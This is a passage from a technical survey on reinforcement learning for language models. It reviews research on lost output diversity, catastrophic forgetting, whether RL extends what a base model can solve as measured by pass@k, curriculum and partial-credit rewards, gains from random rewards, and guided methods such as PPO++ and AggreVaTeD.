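Variety rose a lot on two of the three tasks and barely on the third, while quality fell slightly on two of the three. With reasoning on, variety on NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality dropped from 4.90 to 3.39. The method did not harm ordinary use. When users leave out the role instruction, the model still gives a single answer, and its average score on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2% without reasoning and from 75.8% to 76.8% with it.

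*Forty Shades of Blue* reports that when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the starting model gave 18 different shades and the trained model gave 40. When asked six times for a well-received book, the starting model always chose *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The trained model named six different books, which were different enough to earn the bonus, but four had "night" in the title, including *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

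### Views a model can no longer express

A narrow default would matter less if users could always ask for something else. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users can, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each option reflected one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained three models to favour one side, using SFT for all three, DPO for one and reinforcement learning for another.

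The models soon chose the trained side by default, even on new topics. As training continued, they also became worse at choosing the other side when the prompt told them to, especially with a weaker KL penalty. They mostly failed because they could no longer tell which option matched the requested view, and less often because they refused to follow the instruction. Their ability to argue for the other side in free text lasted longer but eventually declined too.

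Extra training on recognising the two views restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. A developer could therefore give a model a preferred view and still leave it able to represent others. The experiment used deliberately one-sided training, so it does not show how much of this ability commercial models have lost.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

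Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities while a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and reinforcement learning cause. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used rewards of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. For SFT in mathematics and chemistry, they used correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming.

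Gentler training usually causes less forgetting but also teaches less. To allow for this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that each method achieved. As the new skill improved, scores on old tasks stayed nearly constant with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. They fell most sharply when the new skill was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the old tasks. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when they learned chemistry through SFT.

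The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model on prompts from the new task, averaged over the starting model's answers rather than the trained model's, as in the usual penalty. A single curve relating this divergence to forgetting explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, regardless of training method. Developers can measure the divergence without testing every old skill.

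To study the relationship more closely, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it on a new task, in which it saw a digit and had to name any even digit if the digit was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. They measured forgetting on the clothing pictures. The curve now explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights or internal activations had moved explained at most 58%.

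This task has many equally correct solutions, some much closer to the starting network than others. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network initially gives 40% to "4", 8% to "8", 2% to "0" and 50% to odd digits. Answering "0" every time would always be correct, but its KL divergence from the starting network is 3.9 nats. The closest solution drops the odd digits and keeps the proportions among the even ones, giving 80%, 16% and 4%, which is only 0.7 nats away.

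Shenfeld and colleagues constructed SFT labels with these closest proportions. If divergence causes forgetting, SFT on these labels should cause little forgetting. The network did forget less than it did under reinforcement learning, while SFT on arbitrary correct labels made it forget more. The choice of examples therefore mattered more than the choice of method. The closest correct distribution is harder to calculate for a language model, and the researchers tested these labels only on the digit task.

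### Why on-policy training stays close

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that might explain the result. It trains on the model's own text, and it makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these separately on the chemistry task and found that training on the model's own text explained the result. A version of REINFORCE that trained only on the model's correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while a method that made wrong answers less likely but used a fixed dataset behaved like SFT.

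They also proved that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with rewards of 1 and 0 reaches the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. Those conditions do not generally hold for neural networks, and the proof assumes nearly complete optimisation at each round. In the example with answers A, B and C, training with small gradient steps ended 1.02 nats from the starting model, somewhat further than the balanced policy, which was 0.86 nats away. Perfectly imitating a teacher who always wrote B would end 2.3 nats away. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce variety and still stay closer to the starting model than SFT does.

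Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same difference in forgetting with four Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or number puzzles, then tested them on the other tasks, on mathematics and on safety. SFT on a larger model's answers caused substantial forgetting, while GRPO improved the target task with little loss elsewhere. Lowering the SFT learning rate reduced forgetting, but the models then did not reach the same target score even after ten passes through the data. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so the penalty was not the main reason for the lower forgetting.

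A comparison by Chen and colleagues complicates the account in *RL's Razor*. They had each starting model write answers, then used the correct ones for SFT. In theory, this filtered text comes from the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. Yet for a similar gain on the target task, training on it caused much more forgetting than GRPO, possibly because repeated training on a fixed sample teaches the model those particular wordings. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting and took less computation than generating them at every step.

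The result is surprising if one thinks of reinforcement learning as mode-seeking, because one might expect a method that concentrates on a few answers to lose old skills. Chen and colleagues explored this with one-dimensional bell curves. One hump of the target stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. A model with only one hump had to stretch or move it to reach the new task. By the time the model covered 90% of the new hump, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 64 percentage points under forward KL (which corresponds to SFT) and by 70 under reverse KL (which corresponds to reinforcement learning).

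When the model had two humps, the order reversed, and the reverse KL caused less forgetting than the forward KL. The reverse KL moved the spare hump to the new task and left the old one almost unchanged. The forward KL also moved probability away from the old hump, which lost 12 points of overlap. The two-hump case is probably closer to a real language model, which can already write many kinds of text, though two bell curves are a very simple stand-in for one.

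Models can still forget old skills during reinforcement learning. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes catastrophic forgetting as common in training with checkable rewards. Reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than SFT in a controlled comparison and still cause serious forgetting in a long training run that moves the model far from its starting point.

### Forgetting caused by correct examples

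*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) asked whether a teacher's style alone can cause forgetting when all its answers are correct. The paper analysed a simple classifier that chooses between two meanings, each with several equivalent wordings, such as "4" and "four" for the answer to 2 + 2. SFT teaches the classifier which wording the teacher prefers, while a reward for correctness is the same for every wording of an answer.

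A preference for one wording can change the meaning of the output because the classifier picks the single highest-scoring wording. Suppose a teacher always expresses "yes" in one way but "no" in many ways. SFT concentrates its updates on the one "yes" wording, which may then score higher than every "no" wording on old questions where "no" is correct. Liang and colleagues proved that SFT causes some forgetting in this way over a limited period of training, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point causes none.

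The proof depends on strict conditions. The classifier starts with perfect accuracy on the old task and no preference among wordings, and both methods use average updates over unlimited data. The new task's questions must also differ on average from a neutral centre, and the teacher's preference must be stronger for one meaning than for the other. If the teacher has no preference, the average drift in style disappears.

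A real language model always starts with preferences among wordings, and reinforcement learning can amplify them, as the example with A and B shows. Liang and colleagues prove that, for limited data, the upper bound on unwanted movement is lower for reinforcement learning than for SFT, though this does not guarantee less movement in every run. They show that correct examples can cause forgetting through style alone, but not how much of the forgetting in language models happens this way.

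## Whether training goes beyond what the starting model could already write

A model that loses variety during reinforcement learning can also lose correct solutions, and researchers disagree about whether it gains any new ones. Some think reinforcement learning only makes the starting model's rare good answers common, so the starting model limits what training can achieve. Others think training can produce solutions that the starting model would not have written in any realistic number of attempts. The dispute matters to developers deciding how to use their computing power, because if there is a limit, only better pre-training or help from another model can raise it.

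### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that the starting model sets a ceiling on what training can achieve, and most later work responds to that argument. They compared models before and after training with checkable rewards, using the same prompts and sampling settings for both. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ sampled answers solves. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to the AIME competition. For programming and for mathematics with diagrams, they used models that had already been fine-tuned before reinforcement learning.

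The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts ($k = 128$). On AIME 2024, even trained models that started nearly 30 points ahead fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

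The results for individual problems show the same pattern. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the starting and trained versions of the seven-billion-parameter model both solved 19. The starting model solved another 4, and the trained model solved none that the starting model missed. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, the trained model solved about five that the starting model missed in 128 attempts. The starting model solved all of those with 1,024 attempts.

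Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems and followed both measures over time.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

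In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on new problems more than doubled while pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 gained only 3 points and pass@256 lost more than 4. By the end, the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems more than 50 times. Most of the drop in pass@256 therefore came from continuing to train on familiar problems after pass@1 had made most of its gains.

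The crossing is also less consistent than the headline result suggests. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO. On the new problems, the trained models' pass@256 scores ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, close to the starting model's 69.1%. On MATH500, all six scored slightly higher than the starting model. The trained models seem to have tied with the starting model rather than lost to it, although a tie at $k = 256$ still fits the idea of a ceiling.

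The trained model's loss of variety explains part of the pattern. When the researchers raised its temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Sampling 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 helped a little. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. This is surprising because the penalty preserved variety in the path-finding experiments by Wang and colleagues.

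### Would the starting model have written the same solutions?

Yue and colleagues measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the starting model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The trained model's solutions had low perplexities under the starting model, similar to those of the starting model's own most typical solutions. They concluded that the starting model could already write these solutions.

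This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the main comparison covered only two AIME problems and an average can hide a few decisive tokens. If a 1,000-token solution contains ten tokens that the starting model would each write only once in a thousand times, those ten raise the perplexity by about 7% but make the whole solution $10^{30}$ times less likely.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

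Pass@k counts a problem as solved if the final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. This is a serious weakness on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would have a pass@256 of about 23% and a pass@1,024 of about 64%. Language models don't guess uniformly, but some of their successes at large $k$ are probably luck.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On a benchmark of school word problems, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The starting model then had a sound solution for five of six hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained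 model for four of six. The curves behaved the same way on programming problems, where luck is a less likely explanation because a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a guess.

The other limitation is the choice of $k$. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so any model would solve every problem given unlimited attempts. A ceiling is therefore only defined for a stated number of attempts. When $k$ is large, pass@k also understates the gain from making a rare success reliable. If a model solves a problem four times in a thousand attempts, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Training that raised its success rate to 50% would seem like a new ability to anyone who asked once, but it would raise pass@256 by only 36 percentage points.

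### Confidence alone is not enough

Sharpening, in its strict sense, makes a model's already likely answers even more likely, and it needs no information about which answers are correct. Mittal and colleagues tested whether sharpening could account for the gains from reinforcement learning by comparing two kinds of training run that differed only in the reward. In one, the reward was the log-probability that the starting model gave to an answer. In the other, it was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

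They also tried power sampling, which sharpens the model's distribution without training. It approximates sampling whole answers in proportion to $p(y \mid x)^\alpha$, where an $\alpha$ above 1 favours answers that were already likely. The table shows pass@1 on three mathematics competitions for an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with four billion parameters.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
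|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.5% | 27.6% | 9.4% |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 27.6% | 24.4% | 6.9% |
| Trained on log-probability, best checkpoint | 35.4% | 28.5% | 13.6% |
| Trained on log-probability, end of training | 12.0% | 19.9% | 4.9% |
| Trained on correctness, end of training | 40.9% | 32.2% | 16.6% |

Training on log-probability helped for a while and then collapsed, although the reward kept rising. This happened because every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so the reward favours short answers. For example, an answer of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a log-probability of −21, while an answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a log-probability of −14. The shorter answer earns the higher reward, although the model is much less certain of each token. When Mittal and colleagues calculated the reward over a fixed number of tokens, a smaller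 Qwen model finished training with 60.0% on MATH500 instead of 19.6%. It had started at 58.3%, and training on correctness raised it to 66.9%.

The verifier therefore provides information that the model's own confidence does not. Training may still be limited to what the starting model could already write, because the verifier could simply be identifying correct answers that the starting model rarely writes. Training on correctness also raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 45.6% to 66.7%, but this doesn't rule out such a limit, because trained models often lead at 16 attempts and lose that lead with more attempts.

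### Borrowing a few of the trained model's tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the individual token choices that make a trained model better. Training a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then wrote each solution with both models. At every position, a program compared the tokens to which the two models gave the highest probability. If the tokens matched, it sampled the next token from the starting model. If they differed, it used the trained model's choice.

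The program used the trained model's token at only about 4% of positions, but pass@1 rose to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from training. The solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 tokens, and each one affects everything generated after it. The combined solutions were nearly twice as long as the starting model's, although most of their words came from the starting model.

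The choice of first word had an especially large effect. The trained model usually began its solutions with "Alright", and forcing the starting model to do the same raised its pass@1 to 13.2%, achieving 35% of the gain from training. Part of this increase may be noise, because the starting model's score varied by about two points between runs, and forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%. Using the trained model's later choices as well added another 5.2 points.

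The later choices did not follow a simple rule. In a sample of successful solutions, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were openings or pauses such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. The starting model could already write the word, but the rule put it where stopping to check did not help.

The combined system also did well with many attempts.

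| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Starting model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead disappeared by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the combination scored 6 points higher than the trained model, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points. Its lead over the starting model is less certain, with an interval of −0.3 to 10.7 points. An eight-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Training may have taught the model useful choices but also made its solutions too alike, which hid some of the benefit at large $k$. Zhang and colleagues caution that they did not establish this cause and that the combination's results do not prove that training created new lines of reasoning.

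### New combinations of old skills

The clearest evidence that training can go beyond what the starting model could do comes from a task invented so that the model could not have seen it before. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another puts each letter in angle quotation marks. Applying them in that order to "aab" gives "ab" and then "«a»«b»". The researchers first taught an eight-billion-parameter Llama model what each function does. During reinforcement learning, the prompts showed only the functions' names, and the model was rewarded for predicting the correct output.

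Some runs used problems with a single function, while others included problems that applied two functions in a row. The researchers tested the models on chains of up to eight functions that were left out of reinforcement learning. Training on single functions barely helped with longer chains. Training that included pairs raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had never practised chains that long.

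On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead in pass@k shrank as the number of attempts grew, as in mathematics. On longer chains the lead widened, and for five functions it went from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that common benchmarks miss this kind of learning because starting models can already solve most of the problems in a few hundred attempts. Averaging over easy and hard problems can also hide gains on the hard ones.

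The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning on string problems with one or two functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%. The transfer failed completely unless the model had already learned the basic moves of Countdown.

Some of the improvement may come from learning to read the question properly, so it is debatable how new this skill was. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the model's failures on chains of three came from ignoring the chain, for instance by analysing only one function. After training on pairs, that error disappeared, and most of the remaining failures came from misapplying a single function. The result also comes from one model on an artificial task, where the component skills are much easier to separate than in mathematics or writing.

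### Finding problems at the edge of a model's ability

A model trained with ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every rollout fails, so it learns least from the problems that could extend its reach. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to fix this by measuring what the model could solve before each round of training. They sampled up to 256 answers to each problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They chose ten that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it just failed to solve. A stronger model wrote solutions to these 20 problems, which they used for a small amount of supervised fine-tuning. They then ran reinforcement learning on a range of problems chosen to include enough that the model could sometimes solve. They ran this cycle three times.

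The table shows the change in pass@256 from each starting model, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

| Starting model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 points | +8.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 | +17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −14.9 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Average | −0.5 | +9.8 |

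With 256 attempts per problem, ordinary reinforcement learning produced a large gain for one model and a large loss for another, so its average effect seems close to zero. Whether training expands or narrows the range of problems a model can solve depends on the model. After training with the curriculum, the five models together solved 226 of the 538 test problems they had failed to solve before, but failed on 38 they had previously solved.

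The teacher's solutions make this weak evidence about reinforcement learning itself. Cai and colleagues used very few of them, but used them at the point where ordinary training stops making progress. POPE and PrefixRL address the same difficulty by giving the model part of a solution during training. The starting scores also look suspiciously low. The DeepSeek model had already learned from long worked solutions, yet its pass@1 on AIME 2024 was zero. Part of the improvement may come from finishing answers within the length limit or presenting them in the expected form.

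In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues report that prolonged, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can also expand the range of problems a model can solve. Training length alone cannot explain this, because the longer runs by Yue and colleagues narrowed that range.

### Training before the model has seen worked solutions

Whether a model can discover anything new through reinforcement learning may depend on what it learned beforehand. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), researchers pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied reinforcement learning to each copy. In the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on school mathematics problems from about 2% to 18%.

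When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained copy, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose. When they first fine-tuned the copy on worked solutions, pass@32 rose during fine-tuning and then fell slightly during reinforcement learning, while pass@1 kept improving. They suggest that the fine-tuned model had already seen solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning had few new ones to find. If so, fine-tuning may account for part of what looks like a limit of reinforcement learning.

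The result needs several qualifications. For copies pre-trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens, the outcome depended heavily on the random seed, and the researchers reported the best of four runs. In one of the unsuccessful runs, pass@32 fell. On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning added 5 to 10 points but never matched fine-tuning on worked solutions. Testing with 32 attempts also can't rule out that the starting model would overtake the trained one if both were given more. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model led by more than 8 points at 64 attempts but had no lead at 256.

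### When partial credit helps

To study the conditions for learning, Clay and colleagues varied the starting probability of success and the amount of detail in the reward. In their film-quotation task, they compared the all-or-nothing reward, given only at the end, with partial credit based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the quotation. They also trained a model on a single AIME problem.

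| Task and model | Success before training | After end-only reward | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

The starting rate a model needs to learn from the end-only reward is not fixed. A rate of 3.5% was enough for the quotation, but the model given the AIME problem started at 3.9% and stalled at about 10%. Partial credit made the largest difference on the AIME problem because it rewarded progress in solutions that ended with a wrong answer.

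That partial credit contained much of the solution. The problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side factors into $(3x + 2y)(4x - 3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but both counts include $x = y = 0$, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. A larger language model checked each rollout for five steps, including setting up the factorisation, counting the pairs for one factor and subtracting the overlap. Later steps received more reward than earlier ones. The answer 118, the most likely near miss, received 0.6.

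Someone who already knew how to solve the problem had to design this reward, so the experiment cannot directly show that a model would solve an unsolved problem. The researchers also trained and tested on the same problem, so the result does not show whether the model became better at mathematics in general. Clay and colleagues present the experiment as a challenge to the idea of a ceiling, but by the measure that Yue and colleagues used, the model could already solve this problem before training. A model that succeeds 3.9% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts.

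The models with no observed successes are a better test, and none of them began to succeed when given partial credit. Clay and colleagues fine-tuned one model to suppress the correct AIME answer until it never appeared in 128 samples. With partial credit, that model's average reward rose to about 0.6, the amount given for completing all five steps or answering 118, but it never gave the correct answer. The experiment shows that a detailed reward can make a rare success common much faster, and that a model can learn the steps towards an answer it still fails to reach.

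Still, a reward can give partial credit without revealing a solution. It can give points for each test a program passes, or for proving a useful intermediate result in mathematics. The difficulty is designing a reward for progress when nobody knows how to solve the task, without giving the policy an easier way to earn points.

### Gains from random rewards

A model can score higher after reinforcement learning without having learned from the reward. In 2025, researchers found that some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when their rewards were random or wrong. Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with random numbers between 0 and 1 as rewards. They trained on either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 prompts on a wider range of subjects.

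Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved after training on the narrow set of 100 mathematics prompts, but after training on the broad set it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. OLMo 3, an open model from a different developer, did badly with both sets. Its fine-tuned version fell from 86% to about 32% on school mathematics after training on the narrow set, while its scores for general knowledge and following instructions dropped by only two or three points. On the broad set, all three abilities collapsed after about 400 steps.

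Clay and colleagues explain the gains as accidental sharpening. A model writes its most likely answers most often, so those answers receive the most rewards by chance. Training repeatedly on a small set of prompts strengthens those answers, which helps if they are usually correct. This can't fully explain the gains, because random rewards don't depend on the answer and so their average gradient is zero, for the same reason that a baseline does not bias REINFORCE. Any lasting change must come from chance fluctuations that build up or from details of the algorithm, such as clipping. The explanation fits Qwen better than OLMo 3, which already solved 86% of the school problems and should have benefited from becoming more confident, unless its usual answers to the 100 training prompts were mostly wrong.

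A Qwen model's improved mathematics score is weak evidence that it gained a new ability unless the researchers also test a random reward or another family of models. Yuan and colleagues chose a Llama model and an invented task partly for this reason.

### Likely steps and unlikely solutions

Whether training counts as sharpening or discovery depends partly on whether one looks at single steps or whole solutions. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps, and the starting model gets each one right half the time. It would write the whole proof about once in $10^{15}$ attempts, so no feasible test would find it. If training raised the success rate of each step to 95%, the model would complete the proof in about 8% of attempts. Training would only have made already likely steps more reliable, but the finished proof would be new in practice.

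On school and competition mathematics, the curves meet because solutions are often short enough for a starting model to find one in a few hundred attempts, but on long chains of string functions the curves move apart. Training is most likely to expand what a model can write when a problem needs many skills that the model already has but rarely combines successfully. The model also needs some successful attempts or a reward for real progress, and a supply of problems that it hasn't yet mastered. If it lacks a necessary skill altogether, as with Countdown, reinforcement learning on other tasks does not supply it.

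Nearly all these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and short training runs. Yue and colleagues also tested one model closer to the mid-2025 frontier, Mistral's Magistral Medium, against the model it started from. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solved about 7 more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and 8 more of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. The gap narrowed steadily as the number of attempts grew. They could not run the same test on DeepSeek-R1-Zero because its answers were long and sampling enough of them would have taken too much time. They left open what would happen if developers spent as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pre-training.

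Frontier systems have since gone far beyond competition problems. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991. No earlier text contained a proof for the models to copy, so it is no longer plausible that these systems as a whole are limited to existing human solutions. It is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed to the proof, because larger base models, long reasoning and many attempts could also have helped. Separating these causes would require access to the starting model and a very large number of samples from it. Even a million failed attempts at a proof of that length would show only that the starting model was unlikely to write it, which both sides of the dispute already accept.

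## Using another model's text or part of a solution as a guide

If every rollout for a problem fails, reinforcement learning has no success to reinforce. A guide can help some rollouts succeed by supplying part of the text, either from a second model or from the beginning of a known solution. The guide is used only during training, so afterwards the model has to write the whole answer itself.

### Restarting from any point in a text

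A language model's state is only the prompt plus the text so far, so a program can paste in any opening and have the model continue from there. This lets the model practise the end of a proof as often as the beginning, whereas a robot has to return physically to the last step of a task to practise it. The opening can come from a different writer, such as another model.

GRPO gets no learning signal from a problem when every rollout in the group fails. Suppose a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts. The chance that a group of eight rollouts includes at least one success is $1 - 0.999^8$, or 0.8%. If giving the model the first third of a correct solution raises its success rate to 20%, the chance becomes $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. Without the opening, the model would need about 1,800 rollouts to have the same chance.

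This practice only teaches the model to finish a solution it did not start. The methods below differ mainly in how they build on that skill so that the model can solve the problem alone.

### PPO++, AggreVaTeD and D2LOLS

In 2023, Chang and colleagues described the two mismatches in supervised fine-tuning and also proposed a family of guided methods. In each method, one model writes a full text, the program cuts it at a random point, and a model writes a new completion from there. The program then uses the completion's reward to update the trained model with PPO's rule.

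| Method | Who writes the opening | Who writes the completion |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Trained model | Trained model |
| PPO++ | Guide, sometimes the trained model | Trained model |
| AggreVaTeD | Trained model, sometimes the guide | Guide |
| D2LOLS | As in AggreVaTeD for a set number of rounds, then as in PPO++ | As in AggreVaTeD, then as in PPO++ |

PPO++ gives the trained model practice at continuing partial texts it might not produce on its own. AggreVaTeD instead uses the guide to score the trained model's word choices. Suppose the guide continues a half-written summary with "opened" half the time and "was" the other half. When the guide writes the rest, the average reward is 0.60 after "opened" and 0.40 after "was", or 0.50 overall. The advantages, the differences from 0.50, are +0.10 and −0.10, so training makes "opened" more likely. The trained model can then do better than the guide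 by choosing "opened" more than half the time, even though the guide finished every text used for scoring.

Improvements of this kind add up over a text, which leads to the guarantee for AggreVaTeD. If $V$ is a policy's expected reward and $H$ the maximum number of tokens, then at least one policy $\pi$ produced during training satisfies

$$V(\pi) \ge V(\text{guide}) + H\,\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$$

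Here $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the largest average advantage per token that any single policy the model can represent would achieve at the points training visited. It is at least zero if the model can represent the guide, and positive if changing one token at a time would improve on the guide's choices. With 50 tokens and an average advantage of 0.002, the policy beats the guide by 0.1. The guarantee assumes that, averaged over a long run, training does as well as the best single policy would have done. It also covers only one-token improvements, so a better opening doesn't count if the guide couldn't finish it well.

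PPO++ doesn't have this limit, because the trained model finishes its own texts. Its guarantee compares the trained policy with $\pi^*$, the best possible one. Suppose the guide writes half the openings, and training has continued until the best one-token changes would add only $\varepsilon$ on average. Then

$$V(\pi) \ge V(\pi^*) - O\!\left(H^2 \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{d^g(s)}\; \varepsilon\right)$$

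The $O$ omits a constant factor. The fraction divides how often the best policy reaches a partial text $s$ by how often the guide does, and the formula uses the largest value over all $s$. The guide has to reach the partial texts that the best policy would write, even if its finished answers aren't good. If it never writes one of them, the fraction is infinite and the formula guarantees nothing.

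Even a reasonable guide can make the bound very loose. If the best policy always begins with the same 20 tokens, and the guide gives each of them a probability of one half, the fraction is about a million. The formula is more useful for explaining why a guide's openings can help than for predicting how much they will.

D2LOLS first runs AggreVaTeD to match the guide, then PPO++ to improve further. If every update is small enough to be an improvement, the result is at least as good as the guide and has no one-token improvements left. An older method, LOLS, mixed the two kinds of advantage throughout training. Chang and colleagues point out that the two kinds can lead to opposite changes, so LOLS may achieve neither goal.

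### The results from 2023

Chang and colleagues tested these methods on three writing tasks, always with the SFT model as the guide. For film reviews, they trained GPT-2 to write positive continuations, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. The SFT model scored 0.55, AggreVaTeD 0.95, and PPO, PPO++ and D2LOLS all 0.97. On CommonGen, where a model writes a sentence that uses a given set of words, the SFT model had a CIDEr-D score of 14.32. PPO raised it to 16.91 and D2LOLS to 16.96, but the difference between the two methods was much smaller than the variation between three runs. D2LOLS had the smallest gap in scores between prompts with three words and harder prompts with more.

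The model GPT-J was trained to summarize Reddit posts, and another language model, Llama2-13B-chat, compared its summaries with human-written ones. The last column shows the win rate when a reward model picked the best of eight summaries.

| Method | Reward model score | Win rate | Win rate with best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.57 | 44.1% | |
| SFT | 5.68 | 44.3% | 47.6% |
| AggreVaTeD | 5.93 | 49.0% | 54.1% |
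| PPO | 6.01 | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| PPO++ | 6.11 | 55.0% | 60.3% |

Most of the gain over SFT came from reinforcement learning. The guide's openings, used in PPO++, added less than 1 point to PPO's win rate, or nearly 3 points with best-of-8. Each figure comes from one training run, so the differences between PPO and PPO++ could easily be due to chance. The judge was also poor at telling models apart, since it gave almost the same win rate to the models before and after SFT even though their reward model scores were far apart.

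The small gap is to be expected, because PPO started from the same SFT model that served as the guide, so the two models' openings would have been nearly the same at first. Sharing a model made the comparison fair, since neither method had extra information, but it also meant the guide could add little. In 2026, researchers applied the idea to problems the starting model almost never solved, using guides that contained part of the answer.

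### Why hard problems stay unsolved

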